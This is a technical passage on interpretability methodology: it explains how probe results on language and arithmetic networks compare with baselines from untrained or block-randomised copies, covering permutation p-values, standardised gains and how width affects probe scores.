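A fixed random network can do much more if researchers also train the way inputs enter it. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the blocks of two-layer transformers at their random initial weights. They trained only the input embeddings, including those for token positions, and the output weights that turn the final activations into a prediction. There were four algorithmic tasks:

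- **Modular addition:** add two numbers modulo 199.
- **Needle in a haystack:** read up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then recall the value that followed a given marker.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers, written with their digits in reverse order.
- **Parenthesis balancing:** decide whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

The table gives median test accuracy over ten random initialisations.

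| Task | Random blocks, width 1,024 (%) | Random blocks, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 | Only output weights trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 0.4 |
| Needle in a haystack | 100.0 | 7.5 | 100.0 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Decimal addition | 100.0 | 26.6 | 100.0 | 67.5 | 27.3 |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100.0 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 92.3 |

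At width 1,024, the networks with random blocks scored 100% on all four tasks. This is not a probe baseline, because training the embeddings is a much stronger intervention than fitting a probe. A probe is fitted to fixed activations, whereas the optimiser here could change how each number entered the network, and so select which of the many functions available in the random blocks the network computed. The scores bound what random blocks can support with the best inputs.

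The last column is much closer to a probe baseline. Because the embeddings and blocks are untrained, the output weights are in effect a linear probe on the final layer of an untrained copy of the network. On modular addition, this probe fitted 47.9% of roughly 37,600 training pairs but got only 0.4% of the test pairs right, about the chance rate of 1 in 199. It used its 1,024 activations to memorise many sums but did not learn to add. On parenthesis balancing it reached 92.3%, so a probe score of 95% on a trained network of the same width would be weak evidence of learning.

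A block-randomised copy could fall anywhere between these results. It keeps the embeddings that the original network learned together with that network's trained blocks, whereas Zhong and Andreas trained embeddings to work with the specific random blocks in their network.

### Low-dimensional subspaces

Zhong and Andreas attribute the success of random blocks to what they call subspace selection. A wide network's activations can vary in many directions, but a simple algorithm needs only a few. For modular addition, they describe a two-layer transformer that needs a width of only 6. They propose that the trained embeddings steer the activations into a small set of directions in which the random blocks already perform the required calculation. A wider network has more such sets, which is consistent with the failure at width 16.

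In the modular-addition networks with random blocks, the ten directions along which activations varied most accounted for 72.9% of the variance after the embeddings, 63.6% after the first layer and 44.7% after the second. The figures for fully trained networks were 42.0%, 21.5% and 13.8%. The ten most variable individual units accounted for only about 3% of the variance in the random-block networks, so the directions were spread over many units. The pattern was less consistent on other tasks. On needle in a haystack, the variance was more concentrated in the fully trained network after both layers.

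Tasks that need many dimensions are a better test, because random blocks should fail on them. In one experiment, random-block transformers of width 512 had to imitate small, randomly generated transformers, and their error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32. In another, networks of width 128 had to memorise 262,144 arbitrary associations. Those with random blocks memorised 4.5% of them, while fully trained ones memorised 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a random-block network of width 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained one of width 32.

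A linear probe cannot select a subspace in this way because it acts only on activations the blocks have already computed. A probe on an untrained copy can succeed only if those activations already encode the concept in a linearly decodable form, which depends heavily on the concept.

### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible pairs, few enough to work out much of the random baseline by hand. Suppose a researcher fits a probe on a random 30% of the pairs and tests it on the rest. Each number is the first operand in 113 pairs, about 34 of which fall in the training set, so the training set is practically certain to include every number, even though it contains none of the test pairs.

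In a transformer that reads from left to right, the activations at the first position depend only on the first operand. A probe for that operand at this position therefore sees only 113 different activation vectors, all of them during training. In an untrained copy of width 128, these vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear probe can fit any labels to them. It would score 100% on held-out pairs whether the label was the number itself, whether it is even, or the result of a coin toss for each number. A perfect score on the trained network would then be no improvement over the untrained one.

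The result changes if the researcher withholds some numbers entirely from the probe's training set, instead of just some pairs. Untrained embeddings are random and unrelated to each other, so the probe learns nothing from them about numbers it has not seen. The adding network's trained embeddings place the numbers on circles, so a probe that learns to read the angle from some numbers may also read it correctly for others.

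The sum is much harder to read. For any first number, each of the 113 possible sums occurs exactly once as the second number varies, so neither operand on its own carries any information about the sum. A random layer must therefore mix the two numbers nonlinearly, and in a useful way. The trained network does this through products of sines and cosines:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

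where a and b are the two numbers and w is 2π/113 times a whole number.

The argument used for the ten-input parities also limits how well random features can do here. It applies to a fully connected network with one random hidden layer and a separate input for each possible value of each operand, similar to the network in *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025). A quantity can depend on the combination of two numbers, but on neither alone, in 112 × 112 = 12,544 independent ways. None of these has an advantage on average, so 12,544 replaces 184,756, the number of parities, in the earlier limit.

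The expected R² for the cosine of the sum, or for whether the sum equals 7, is therefore at most d/12,544, even if the probe is fitted on all the pairs. That is 1.0% at width 128, 4.1% at width 512 and 41% at width 5,120. The baseline for the sum is very low in a network of modest width, but not necessarily at the width of a large LLM, because the task has so few inputs.

A transformer complicates the calculation because both operands share one set of embeddings. Addition also gives the same result in either order, and about 30% of held-out pairs appear in the training set in reverse order. If an untrained network barely records operand order at the probed position, the probe can copy some of these answers from the reversed pairs without computing the sum. Keeping both orders of a pair on the same side of the split removes this shortcut.

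Other trained networks can also serve as a reference. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) froze networks trained on addition modulo 113 and fitted linear probes for the difference between the two numbers, using a random 60% of 6,328 pairs. It compared networks that had grokked, meaning they began to generalise long after fitting their training examples, with networks that had not. Late in training, probes on the grokked networks had higher test accuracy. The networks had the same architecture, so extra width is an unlikely explanation.

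### Single digits and combinations of digits

In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) found a similar contrast between easy and hard concepts in a transformer of width 256. The network takes the digits of a whole number n and outputs the next term of its Collatz sequence, which is n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd. The numbers are in base 8, so the last digit of n is its remainder after division by 8.

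The linear probes read the final encoder activations, averaged over positions. The baselines were an untrained encoder and the raw digits.

| Representation | Remainder of n after division by 16 (% accuracy) | Leading digit of the next term | Total carry depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw digits | 100.0 | 60.7 | 86.3 |
| Untrained encoder | 100.0 | 85.2 | 90.4 |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 100.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |
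| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.2 |

The remainder depends on at most two input digits, and probes recover it perfectly from all four representations. A probe for it on the trained network would be reading the last digits of the input, which could be mistaken for evidence that the network had learned number theory. The leading digit of the next term can depend on a carry that passes through several positions. For this digit, probe accuracy is 38.8 points higher with the trained encoder than with the raw digits. The untrained encoder gives 24.5 points of that gain, so random layers account for almost two thirds of it.

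By step 2,000, probe accuracy for the leading digit was already 8.7 points higher than on the untrained encoder, although the network began to generalise only around step 44,000. The final gain was 14.3 points, so more than half of it came before the network could do the task reliably on new numbers.

As with parts of speech, the untrained encoder gave much better results with more training data. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze trained and random encoders and trained a new decoder on each. With 1,000 training numbers, the decoder reached 96% accuracy on a trained encoder and 27% on a random one. With 50,000, it reached more than 99% on the random encoder. A decoder is far more powerful than a linear probe, so this result is more like Zhong and Andreas's result than like a probe baseline.

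### The baseline for a planning agent

Some studies of small networks use baselines without random layers. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent has three recurrent convolutional layers, each with 32 activations for every square of an 8 × 8 board. Linear probes predict whether the agent will later step onto a square, or push a box off it, and in which direction. Each of these two concepts has five classes, the four directions and "never".

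One set of probes reads the 32 activations at a single square, and another reads the 288 activations in the surrounding 3 × 3 block. Because most squares belong to the "never" class, Bush and colleagues score the probes by macro F1, which gives every class equal weight. The probes on the agent do far better than the baseline, and using the 3 × 3 block instead of a single square helps them very little.

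The baseline probe takes the raw board as input rather than an untrained agent's activations. The board has seven values per square, so the baseline has 7 inputs for a single square and 63 for a 3 × 3 block, compared with 32 and 288 for the agent's probe. Convolutions also pass information between neighbouring squares, so even an untrained agent's activations at one square reflect the squares around it, whereas the raw values describe only that square. The baseline improved considerably when it was given the 3 × 3 block, which suggests that neighbouring squares matter. An untrained agent might therefore have scored higher than the raw board.

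Measuring that would require running both agents on the same recorded games, with labels taken from the trained agent's moves. An untrained agent playing its own games would move almost at random, which would change the concept being probed. Besides probing, Bush and colleagues altered the activations along the probes' directions, which steered the agent towards different plans.

### Probes at successive stages of training

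Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, tracked probes through training but did not include an untrained copy of the network. The network learns to complete sentences from an artificial grammar with eight symbols at each level. In the test sentences, every symbol expands into three others, so three rounds of expansion produce 27 tokens. The network reads the first 26 tokens and predicts the last. It never receives the hidden symbols that generated them.

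Parley fitted linear probes for three hidden symbols after 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152 training steps. The networks had 6 layers of width 512 or 12 layers of width 256. Each symbol became readable at the stage when the network's predictions began to require it. The two symbols that produce three tokens each became readable first, one before the other, and the symbol that produces nine tokens became readable last.

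Architecture and width stay fixed across these checkpoints, so width alone cannot explain the rise in accuracy. But by the first checkpoint, the network had already learned to predict the last token from the two before it, and training may have made other information easier or harder for a probe to read. The improvement since that checkpoint could therefore be larger or smaller than the gain over an untrained network.

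The grammar gives some idea of the missing baseline. Each of the eight three-token symbols can produce only 16 triples, 128 in total, and each triple belongs to only one symbol. With 32,768 training sentences, a probe would see every triple many times and might memorise some of them from random activations. Each of the eight nine-token symbols can produce 65,536 strings, 524,288 in total, which is far too many to memorise. The random baseline for nine-token symbols is therefore probably close to the chance rate of 12.5%, which makes their probe results more convincing.

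### Cheap copies and complete inputs

In a task like modular addition, a researcher can record the activations for every possible input, so the choice of inputs adds no sampling error. The remaining variation comes from the network's weights and how the researcher splits the data. The exact rules also set the best possible score, which is 100% for the Othello board because the moves determine every tile. Researchers rarely have either advantage with natural language. When a task has so few inputs, however, the probe can memorise many of them, so the split needs more care than it would with ordinary text.

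Small networks are also quick enough to train many times. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trains a network with 11,856 parameters and a width of 16 on modular arithmetic. A representative run took 67 seconds on an ordinary processor, which was faster than on a high-end graphics chip. A hundred such runs in sequence would take less than two hours. Untrained copies take even less time, because the researcher only has to draw the weights and fit the probe. With a hundred copies of each kind, a researcher can compare the range of trained scores with the range of random baselines, whereas the Othello comparison relied on a single randomised network.

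## BERT and Pythia against one hundred randomised copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard, posted December 2025, revised November 2026) turns the comparison between trained and random networks into a statistical test by using many randomised copies. Two of its experiments each compare BERT with 20 randomised copies, and the third compares Pythia-160M with 100.

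The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis still found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the very large number of comparisons it made.

### A p-value from random networks

The researcher first chooses a score, such as held-out accuracy, and measures it on the trained network. They then repeat the whole probing procedure on B random copies, fitting a new probe each time, and compute

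p = (1 + number of random scores at or above the trained score) / (B + 1)

The null hypothesis is that the trained network's score is another draw from the distribution of the randomised copies' scores. If so, and if no scores tie, the trained network is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. It therefore gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

The two 1s in the formula count the trained network itself. Without them, a researcher with 20 copies would get a p-value of 0.05 or less whenever the trained network came first or second out of 21, which would happen by chance 9.5% of the time.

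| Random copies (B) | Smallest possible p | Copies that can match or beat the trained network at p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0476 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 49 |

The test is valid for any B, but with 20 copies the trained network has to beat all of them to reach significance. The test is also one-sided, so a trained layer that scored below all the random copies would get p = 1. The p-value alone therefore wouldn't show when training had made a property harder to read, as it did for word content in the LSTM encoders.

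About one test in twenty can still give a false positive when the copies are fully random, so Méloux and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain. A real gain over random can also have an uninteresting explanation. The Othello colour probe, for example, beat the untrained network but did no better than a record of where players had put their discs.

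### Sentiment and part of speech in BERT

Both BERT experiments use BERT-base, a 2018 English model with 12 layers of width 768, and compare each layer with the same layer in 20 untrained copies. Ten-fold cross-validation splits the sentences into ten parts, then fits a probe on nine and tests it on the tenth, repeating until each part has been the test set once.

| | Sentiment | Part of speech |
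|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews | 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a news collection |
| Probe input | Average of the activations in a sentence | Activations at a single token |
| Label | Positive or negative | Part-of-speech tag |
| Trained layers above the simple baseline | All, by a wide margin over guessing | Peak in the middle layers |
| Trained layers above the untrained copies | None | Middle layers only |

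On sentiment, every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but the test could not distinguish any of them from the untrained copies. However, the standardised gain over random rose clearly towards the later layers.

The random baseline is probably strong because averaging a sentence's random word codes roughly preserves which words occurred. A probe can then learn that the codes for words like "awful" tend to go with negative reviews, much as a classifier based on word counts would.

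Part-of-speech accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, the only ones where it was higher than in the untrained copies. This is a little surprising, because Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoder did far worse than the trained ones with similarly few labels. BERT's skip connections may explain some of the difference, since they carry each token's identity through the random blocks, but the probes and texts also differed.

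Méloux and colleagues warn that the layers failing the test may still contain part-of-speech information. An untrained copy also contains much of it, because word identity alone predicts most tags. Failing the test means only that the researcher could not detect any gain from training. They suggest contrasting part-of-speech tagging with a task whose answer a linear probe cannot read from the tokens.

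### Layers that fail the test

With only 20 copies, the test can easily miss a moderate gain. If the random scores follow a normal distribution and the trained layer's score is two standard deviations above their mean, the trained layer would beat all 20 copies only 63% of the time. With 100 copies, of which up to four may match or beat it, it would pass 92% of the time. The sentiment result is therefore compatible with a real but modest benefit from training, and the upward trend in the later layers suggests one.

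The number of sentences matters too. If a probe is right on 80% of 1,000 test sentences, its accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a gain of one or two points might not hold up on new sentences. More test sentences would make such a gain easier to confirm, but more training sentences might shrink it, as they did for Zhang and Bowman.

Each cross-validation probe for sentiment had 900 training sentences and 768 activations as inputs. By Cover's count, a linear probe with that many inputs can typically fit random labels on up to about 1,536 examples, so it could probably fit its training data perfectly on either the trained or the randomised networks. With so little data, the choice of regularisation could easily change the held-out scores and the gap between the two kinds of network.

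The result is also limited to one small model and one way of combining activations. A larger language model might represent how negation or irony affects sentiment, which an average of random word codes cannot capture. Showing the difference would require testing the probe on sentences whose sentiment depends on negation or irony.

Testing many layers raises the chance of a false positive, as in the salmon study. If the tests on BERT's 12 layers were independent and no layer had a real gain, at least one would still pass about 44% of the time. The layers of one network resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, would require p ≤ 0.0042 and therefore at least 239 copies. With only 20 copies, the part-of-speech layers could not have passed, however large their gains.

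*Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, has a less wasteful solution. It compares the highest score across all layers with the highest score across all layers in each run with shuffled labels. The same p-value formula then accounts for the search over layers. A researcher could do this with random networks by recording the highest layer score from each copy, preferably after subtracting each layer's average random score, since random baselines can differ with depth.

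### Place coordinates in Pythia-160M

The third experiment uses data from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings, and ran each name through a language model. They then fitted ridge regressions to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token. Their probes on the Llama-2 models reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91. They took this as evidence that language models learn linear representations of space, but noted that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

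Méloux and colleagues fitted similar regressions to Pythia-160M, but averaged the activations over all the tokens in a name. They compared the model with 100 block-randomised copies, which kept its trained token embeddings.

- **Embeddings:** R² was about 0.45 before any block had processed the name, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing.
- **Random blocks:** R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer.
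- **Trained blocks:** R² was slightly higher than with random blocks, and the final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random copies.

So a good part of the apparent map is present before the transformer layers process the input. Barenholtz found the same in larger models in *World Properties without World Models* (2026). In Pythia-2.8B, the average of a name's token embeddings gave an R² of 0.52 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. Word2Vec, an older set of word embeddings that ignore context, did about as well, at 0.54 and 0.57.

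Word associations can explain this without assuming an internal map. Names of places farther south tend to have embeddings closer to those of words like "mozambican" and "dengue". Some names also include their location. About a quarter of the names Gurnee and Tegmark collected originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the last token of a common state name, but averaging over all the tokens puts "Iowa" back into the probe's input. The effect may be small, though, since Barenholtz got almost as high an R² from the last token's embedding alone (0.50 and 0.57).

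### Why random blocks lowered the score

In most of the earlier experiments, random layers improved the probe's performance. Here they reduced R² by about 0.07, roughly a sixth of the R² obtained from the embeddings. This experiment differs from the earlier ones in at least two ways.

First, the random blocks add no width. Pythia-160M has 768 activations per token both before and after them, whereas the random sentence encoders turned 300 numbers per word into thousands of features. Second, a weighted sum of the trained embeddings can already recover location, so random nonlinear mixing has little to add and can make location harder to recover. For part of speech, random layers can bring in information about neighbouring words, but the place probe already averages over the whole name.

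This makes a gain over random blocks harder to interpret. For example, a trained layer with an R² of 0.42 (an invented figure) would beat the block-randomised copies by 0.04 but fall 0.03 short of the embeddings. The trained blocks would damage the location information less than random blocks do, but they would not make location easier to read than it already was in the embeddings. A claim that the blocks build a better representation of space therefore also needs a comparison with the embeddings.

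Barenholtz made that comparison for Pythia-2.8B. At a layer chosen on validation data, R² was 0.76 for latitude and 0.79 for longitude, well above the values for the token embeddings. The trained blocks in that model clearly make location easier to read. They do this partly by combining the tokens of multi-token names, but averaging the embeddings over each name did not eliminate the difference.

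### Full and block-only randomisation

The BERT and Pythia experiments use the same formula to test different hypotheses. The BERT copies have random embeddings, while the Pythia copies keep the trained ones, so only the BERT tests include the effect of training the embeddings.

Let S be the trained network's score, K the average score of block-randomised copies and U the average score of untrained copies. Then

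S − U = (S − K) + (K − U)

The first bracket is the gain from trained blocks, and the second is what trained embeddings contribute when the blocks are random. For Pythia-160M, K was about 0.38 at the last layer. U would probably be much lower, because untrained embeddings give "Kenya" and "Nairobi" unrelated vectors. Most of the gain over an untrained copy could come from the embeddings, and a researcher who reported only S − U might wrongly credit it to the blocks. The split is approximate, because the embeddings and blocks were trained together and random blocks may use the embeddings badly.

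The same change would probably make the BERT tests harder to pass. Trained embeddings tend to give words with similar meaning or grammar similar vectors, so block-randomised copies should score higher than untrained ones on both sentiment and part of speech. The layers tested on sentiment showed no detectable gain even over the untrained copies. Some of the middle layers that passed on part of speech might fail against the block-randomised copies.

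Shuffling the labels is a different kind of control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted probes with 8,192 inputs to only 100 prompts, and checked for overfitting by shuffling the labels 200 times per layer and rerunning the entire procedure each time. But an untrained BERT would very likely pass the same test on sentiment, because its activations depend on the words in the review, which are related to the real labels.

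Shuffling also takes much less compute than using random networks, because the activations stay the same. *Excess Separability* estimates that 1,000 shuffles for a 24-layer model take seconds on a laptop with a suitable linear probe. Each random network needs a new pass over all the inputs, though it needs no retraining.

Not every way of randomising a network works for every method. Random rotation of the activations at the layer under study is among the cheap options that Méloux and colleagues list. For a ridge probe this would be useless. If Q is a rotation, h the activations and w the probe's weights, then

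(Qw)·(Qh) = w·h

and Qw has the same length as w, so the penalty doesn't change either. The probe would make exactly the same predictions on every rotated copy. All B random scores would tie with the trained one, and p would always be 1.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

The standardised gain in the Pythia experiment is

Z = (trained score − mean random score) / standard deviation of the random scores

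Z measures the gain over the random copies in units of their standard deviation, so a small gain can give a large Z if the copies barely differ. If the copies had a mean R² of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.002, a trained layer at 0.43 would have a Z of 25, although its gain would be only 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the same Z would mean a gain of 0.25. The actual improvement was slight, so the real case is probably closer to the first example, with its small standard deviation.

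Raising R² from 0.38 to 0.43 has little practical effect, because it reduces the root-mean-square error of the predicted coordinates by only about 4%. In Pythia-2.8B, R² for latitude rises from 0.52 at the embeddings to 0.76 at the selected layer, which reduces the error by about 29%.

With 100 randomised copies, a trained layer that beats them all gets p = 0.0099 whether its score is 3 or 25 standard deviations above their mean, so a larger Z does not lower the p-value further. A smaller p-value would require more copies or an assumption about how random scores are distributed far beyond the range that 100 copies cover.

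Z can also be misleading when comparing models of different sizes. A wider random layer averages over more random features, so its score should vary less between draws. The same gain in R² could then give a larger Z in a wide network than in a narrow one. A researcher ranking models by Z might conclude that the wider model had learned more when only its random baseline was more stable. Reporting the gain over random in R² or accuracy, along with the spread of the random scores, avoids this problem.

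One remedy is to require a minimum gain in accuracy as well as statistical significance. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if its accuracy is significantly above that of probes with shuffled labels and at least 5% higher on average. The exact threshold is arbitrary, but the same rule would work with random networks and would stop a negligible gain from looking important just because the baseline accuracy varies very little.

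A probe can achieve a sizeable gain in R² by recognising countries, without representing where places lie within them. Barenholtz found that predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Fixed vectors from Wikipedia, one for each article, matched Pythia-2.8B on R², at about 0.79, but their median error was 2,448 km, compared with 1,192 km for Pythia-2.8B.

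The train-test split also affects what a gain means. Random cross-validation usually puts places from the same country in both the training and test sets. When Barenholtz held out each continent in turn, every representation did worse than predicting the mean coordinates of the held-out places. Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time and found that the Llama-2 probes still did better than chance, but their error on a measure based on the ranking of nearby places more than doubled. A trained network could therefore beat all 100 random copies by recognising familiar countries more reliably, with the same p-value as if it had learned a map.

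## Probe accuracy in language models of different sizes

Larger language models usually give higher probe scores. Researchers need an untrained copy of the model at every size they compare to find out how much of the rise comes from training, but few studies include these copies. The place probes on Pythia-160M had a precise baseline from a hundred block-randomised copies, but only at that size.

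### Grammaticality in 25 models

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, a July 2026 study of 25 models from five families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, found one of the clearest rises in probe success with model size. It tested whether probes could tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 datasets that each target one kind of error. A typical pair is "these dogs like to jump" and "these dogs likes to jump". The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets (9 of 67) in Pythia-14M and on 94.0% (63 of 67) in Qwen3-14B. Width rises from 128 to 5,120 between these two models, as it does between the adding network and Pythia-12B.

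The study used mass-mean probes, which are simpler than the linear probes described so far. The researchers average the activations of the grammatical sentences (μ₁) and of the ungrammatical ones (μ₀), and take the difference:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe labels a new sentence grammatical if θ·x is positive, where x is the sentence's list of activations after centring. The researchers computed θ from 1,600 examples drawn from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested the probe on BLiMP. They repeated this 100 times with different samples.

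A probe needs only a 5-point lead in accuracy over shuffled labels to count as successful, so a 94% success rate does not mean 94% accuracy. In five of the strongest models, the successful probes averaged only 66.6% accuracy on English. Many datasets could therefore cross the threshold after a fairly small rise in accuracy.

The study had two main controls for false positives:

- **Shuffled labels.** The researchers refitted this control for every model, so it always had the right width. But accuracy on held-out sentences stays near chance at any width when the labels are shuffled.
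- **The token before the error.** In the example above, this is "dogs". The two sentences are still identical at that point, so a model that reads from left to right has identical activations for both, whether or not anyone has trained it. Other pairs differ earlier, but neither sentence is ungrammatical yet. Probes at this position scored between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above the shuffled-label control, which is why the researchers set the threshold at 5 points.

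The researchers also checked that the probes weren't just detecting improbable sentences. They fitted some probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, and average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model. This is good evidence about what the probes detect in trained models. But none of these controls would reveal an advantage that wider layers have before training, and the main experiments include no untrained copies of the models.

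The random baseline is likely to be low here, for three reasons. Fitting a mass-mean probe only involves computing two averages, with no search for a hyperplane that happens to fit the training labels. The researchers also subtracted each token's average activations, which removes much of the information a probe could get from an untrained network. Finally, the training and test sentences came from different collections, so learning which words tend to appear in bad sentences would seldom help. Most of the rise from 13.4% to 94.0% is therefore probably due to the language models' training, but nobody has measured how much.

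The random-network baseline might matter more in the study's second experiment, which fitted each probe on a single BLiMP dataset. Accuracy was higher when the training and test datasets shared more words, and a probe on an untrained copy of the model could also benefit from shared words. Success at the final token ranged from 7.8% in Pythia-14M to 94.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, and the number of parameters explained 59% of the variation between models.

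### Untrained Pythia models at two sizes

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, compared what Pythia models encode with what they output at different stages of training. Their linear probes read the final layer at the last position in a prompt, and they ran the same probes at step 0, before any training. For subject–verb agreement, the probe classified the subject as singular or plural, with a chance rate of 0.5.

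| Agreement task | Example | Pythia-1B, untrained | Pythia-6.9B, untrained | Both models, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The keys to the cabinet… | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Varied prepositional phrases | The judge by the street… | 0.53 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Subject relative clause | The author that admires the senators… | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Probes reach a perfect score on both trained models, but their scores on the untrained models differ, so the gains over the untrained baseline differ too. With relative clauses, the gain is 0.44 in the smaller model and 0.27 in the larger one, which is twice as wide and twice as deep.

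The relative-clause task probably has a higher baseline because the verb inside the clause agrees with the subject. A probe can use "admires" to classify the subject as singular, even if the noun was not in the probe's training set. The same six verbs appear in the training and test sets, so an untrained network only has to preserve which verb form was in its input.

The evidence that the larger model has a higher baseline is weak, though. It scored higher on two of the three tasks but lower on the third, where it scored 0.43, which is below chance. He and colleagues could not determine why. Each score comes from a single set of initial weights, and the prompts use only 20 or 30 different subject nouns, so differences of 0.1 or more may be noise.

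Some other tasks had much higher baselines in Pythia-6.9B. On three tasks that compare two numbers, such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", probes scored 0.86 to 0.89 on the untrained model and 0.99 to 1.00 on the trained one. Yet the trained model ranked the right answer above the wrong one only 63% of the time when asked for the greater number, and only 45% when asked for the smaller. Its probe scores alone could therefore give the false impression that it had learned to compare numbers.

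He and colleagues think the probe learns a value for each number from its token. Write v(a) for the value that the probe assigns to the number a. The first number, a, is greater than the second, b, whenever

v(a) − v(b) > 0

A weighted sum can compute this if the activations identify both numbers and their order. The prompts use the 98 numbers from 2 to 99. The test pairs are new, but their numbers also appear in the training pairs, so the probe could learn all the values.

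Width could matter a great deal for number comparison, because a probe needs 196 independent directions to set a separate value for each number in each position. Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 activations. A network of width 128 has too few, although approximate values would still put many pairs in the right order. An untrained LLM could therefore outscore an untrained small network on this task.

The highest baseline was 0.92, on a task about names. One prompt reads "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", and the probe must classify the recipient as the first or second person named. A matching prompt swaps the names in the last two sentences. Because both prompts contain the same words, a classifier that only counts words would score at chance. The untrained transformer must therefore preserve information about word order, which makes it a much stronger baseline than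 word counts.

### Two meanings of a matched width

He and colleagues also replaced the activations of Pythia-6.9B with random numbers from a normal distribution, keeping the same number of columns and the same data split. They ran this control for simple agreement and for the task about names, and on simple agreement the probes stayed near chance. When the labels were shuffled instead, probes on the real activations scored below 0.56 on all the agreement, name and number tasks.

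Gaussian features match the width of the layer, but unlike the random features of an untrained network, they don't depend on the input. A probe can use them to memorise training examples, but not to predict the labels of new ones.

| Control | Same width as the trained layer? | Do the features depend on the input? | Are the labels real? | Expected held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Yes | Yes | No | Near chance |
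| Gaussian features | Yes | No | Yes | Near chance |
| Untrained copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anywhere from chance to perfect |

The last two rows differ widely on the name task. Gaussian features have 4,096 columns but no information about the names, so they should give about 0.5, while the untrained copy gives 0.92. A near-chance score on Gaussian features is therefore a poor guide to how well random layers would do.

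### Single activations in three untrained models

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for concepts in individual activations, without fitting a weighted sum. They used 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, each defined by up to 50 tokens. For every activation, they compared how often it was positive for the concept's tokens (p₊) and for the rest of the vocabulary (p₋):

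score = (1 + |p₊ − p₋|) / 2

The score is 0.5 if the sign of the activation carries no information about the concept, and 1 if it perfectly separates the concept's tokens from other tokens. Each concept gets the score of its best activation. The table shows these scores averaged over concepts, for trained models and for copies with random weights.

| Model | Width | Untrained | Trained | Gain over random |
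|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0.160 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0.193 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.679 | 0.844 | 0.165 |

Mistral is the widest of the three models and has the highest trained score, 0.081 above Gemma's. But Mistral's untrained copy already scores 0.076 above Gemma's, so training adds only 0.005 to the lead. Qwen gains the most over its untrained copy, so ranking the models by gain instead of trained score would put Qwen first.

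A wider layer gives this method more activations to choose from, so the best one is likely to score higher by chance. If every activation had a random sign for each of 50 tokens, the best of 128 activations would score about 0.60 on average, and the best of 2,560 about 0.63. The untrained Gemma and Qwen copies score slightly less than that. Choosing the best activation is therefore enough to explain why these two copies score above 0.5, though Nalagatla and colleagues attribute the excess in untrained copies to similarities between input embeddings.

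The search doesn't explain Mistral's higher baseline, though. Going from 2,560 to 4,096 activations adds less than 0.005 to the expected best score, but the untrained Mistral scores about 0.07 higher than the other two untrained models. Nalagatla and colleagues suggest that its smaller vocabulary, of about 32,000 tokens, is responsible. They used only one random seed for each model, so the difference could also come from chance variation between initialisations.

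At a threshold of 0.75, nearly all the concepts were detectable in the three trained models, but only 11 of 175 were in the untrained copy of Mistral and none were in the untrained copies of Gemma and Qwen. This method tests units one at a time, and a single random unit is a poor detector for most concepts. A linear probe combines thousands of units, so these low baselines are a poor guide to how well a probe would do on the same untrained copies.

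### Sparse autoencoders on randomised Pythia models

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use them to look for concepts without choosing which ones in advance. The units that switch the directions on are called latents, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or topic.

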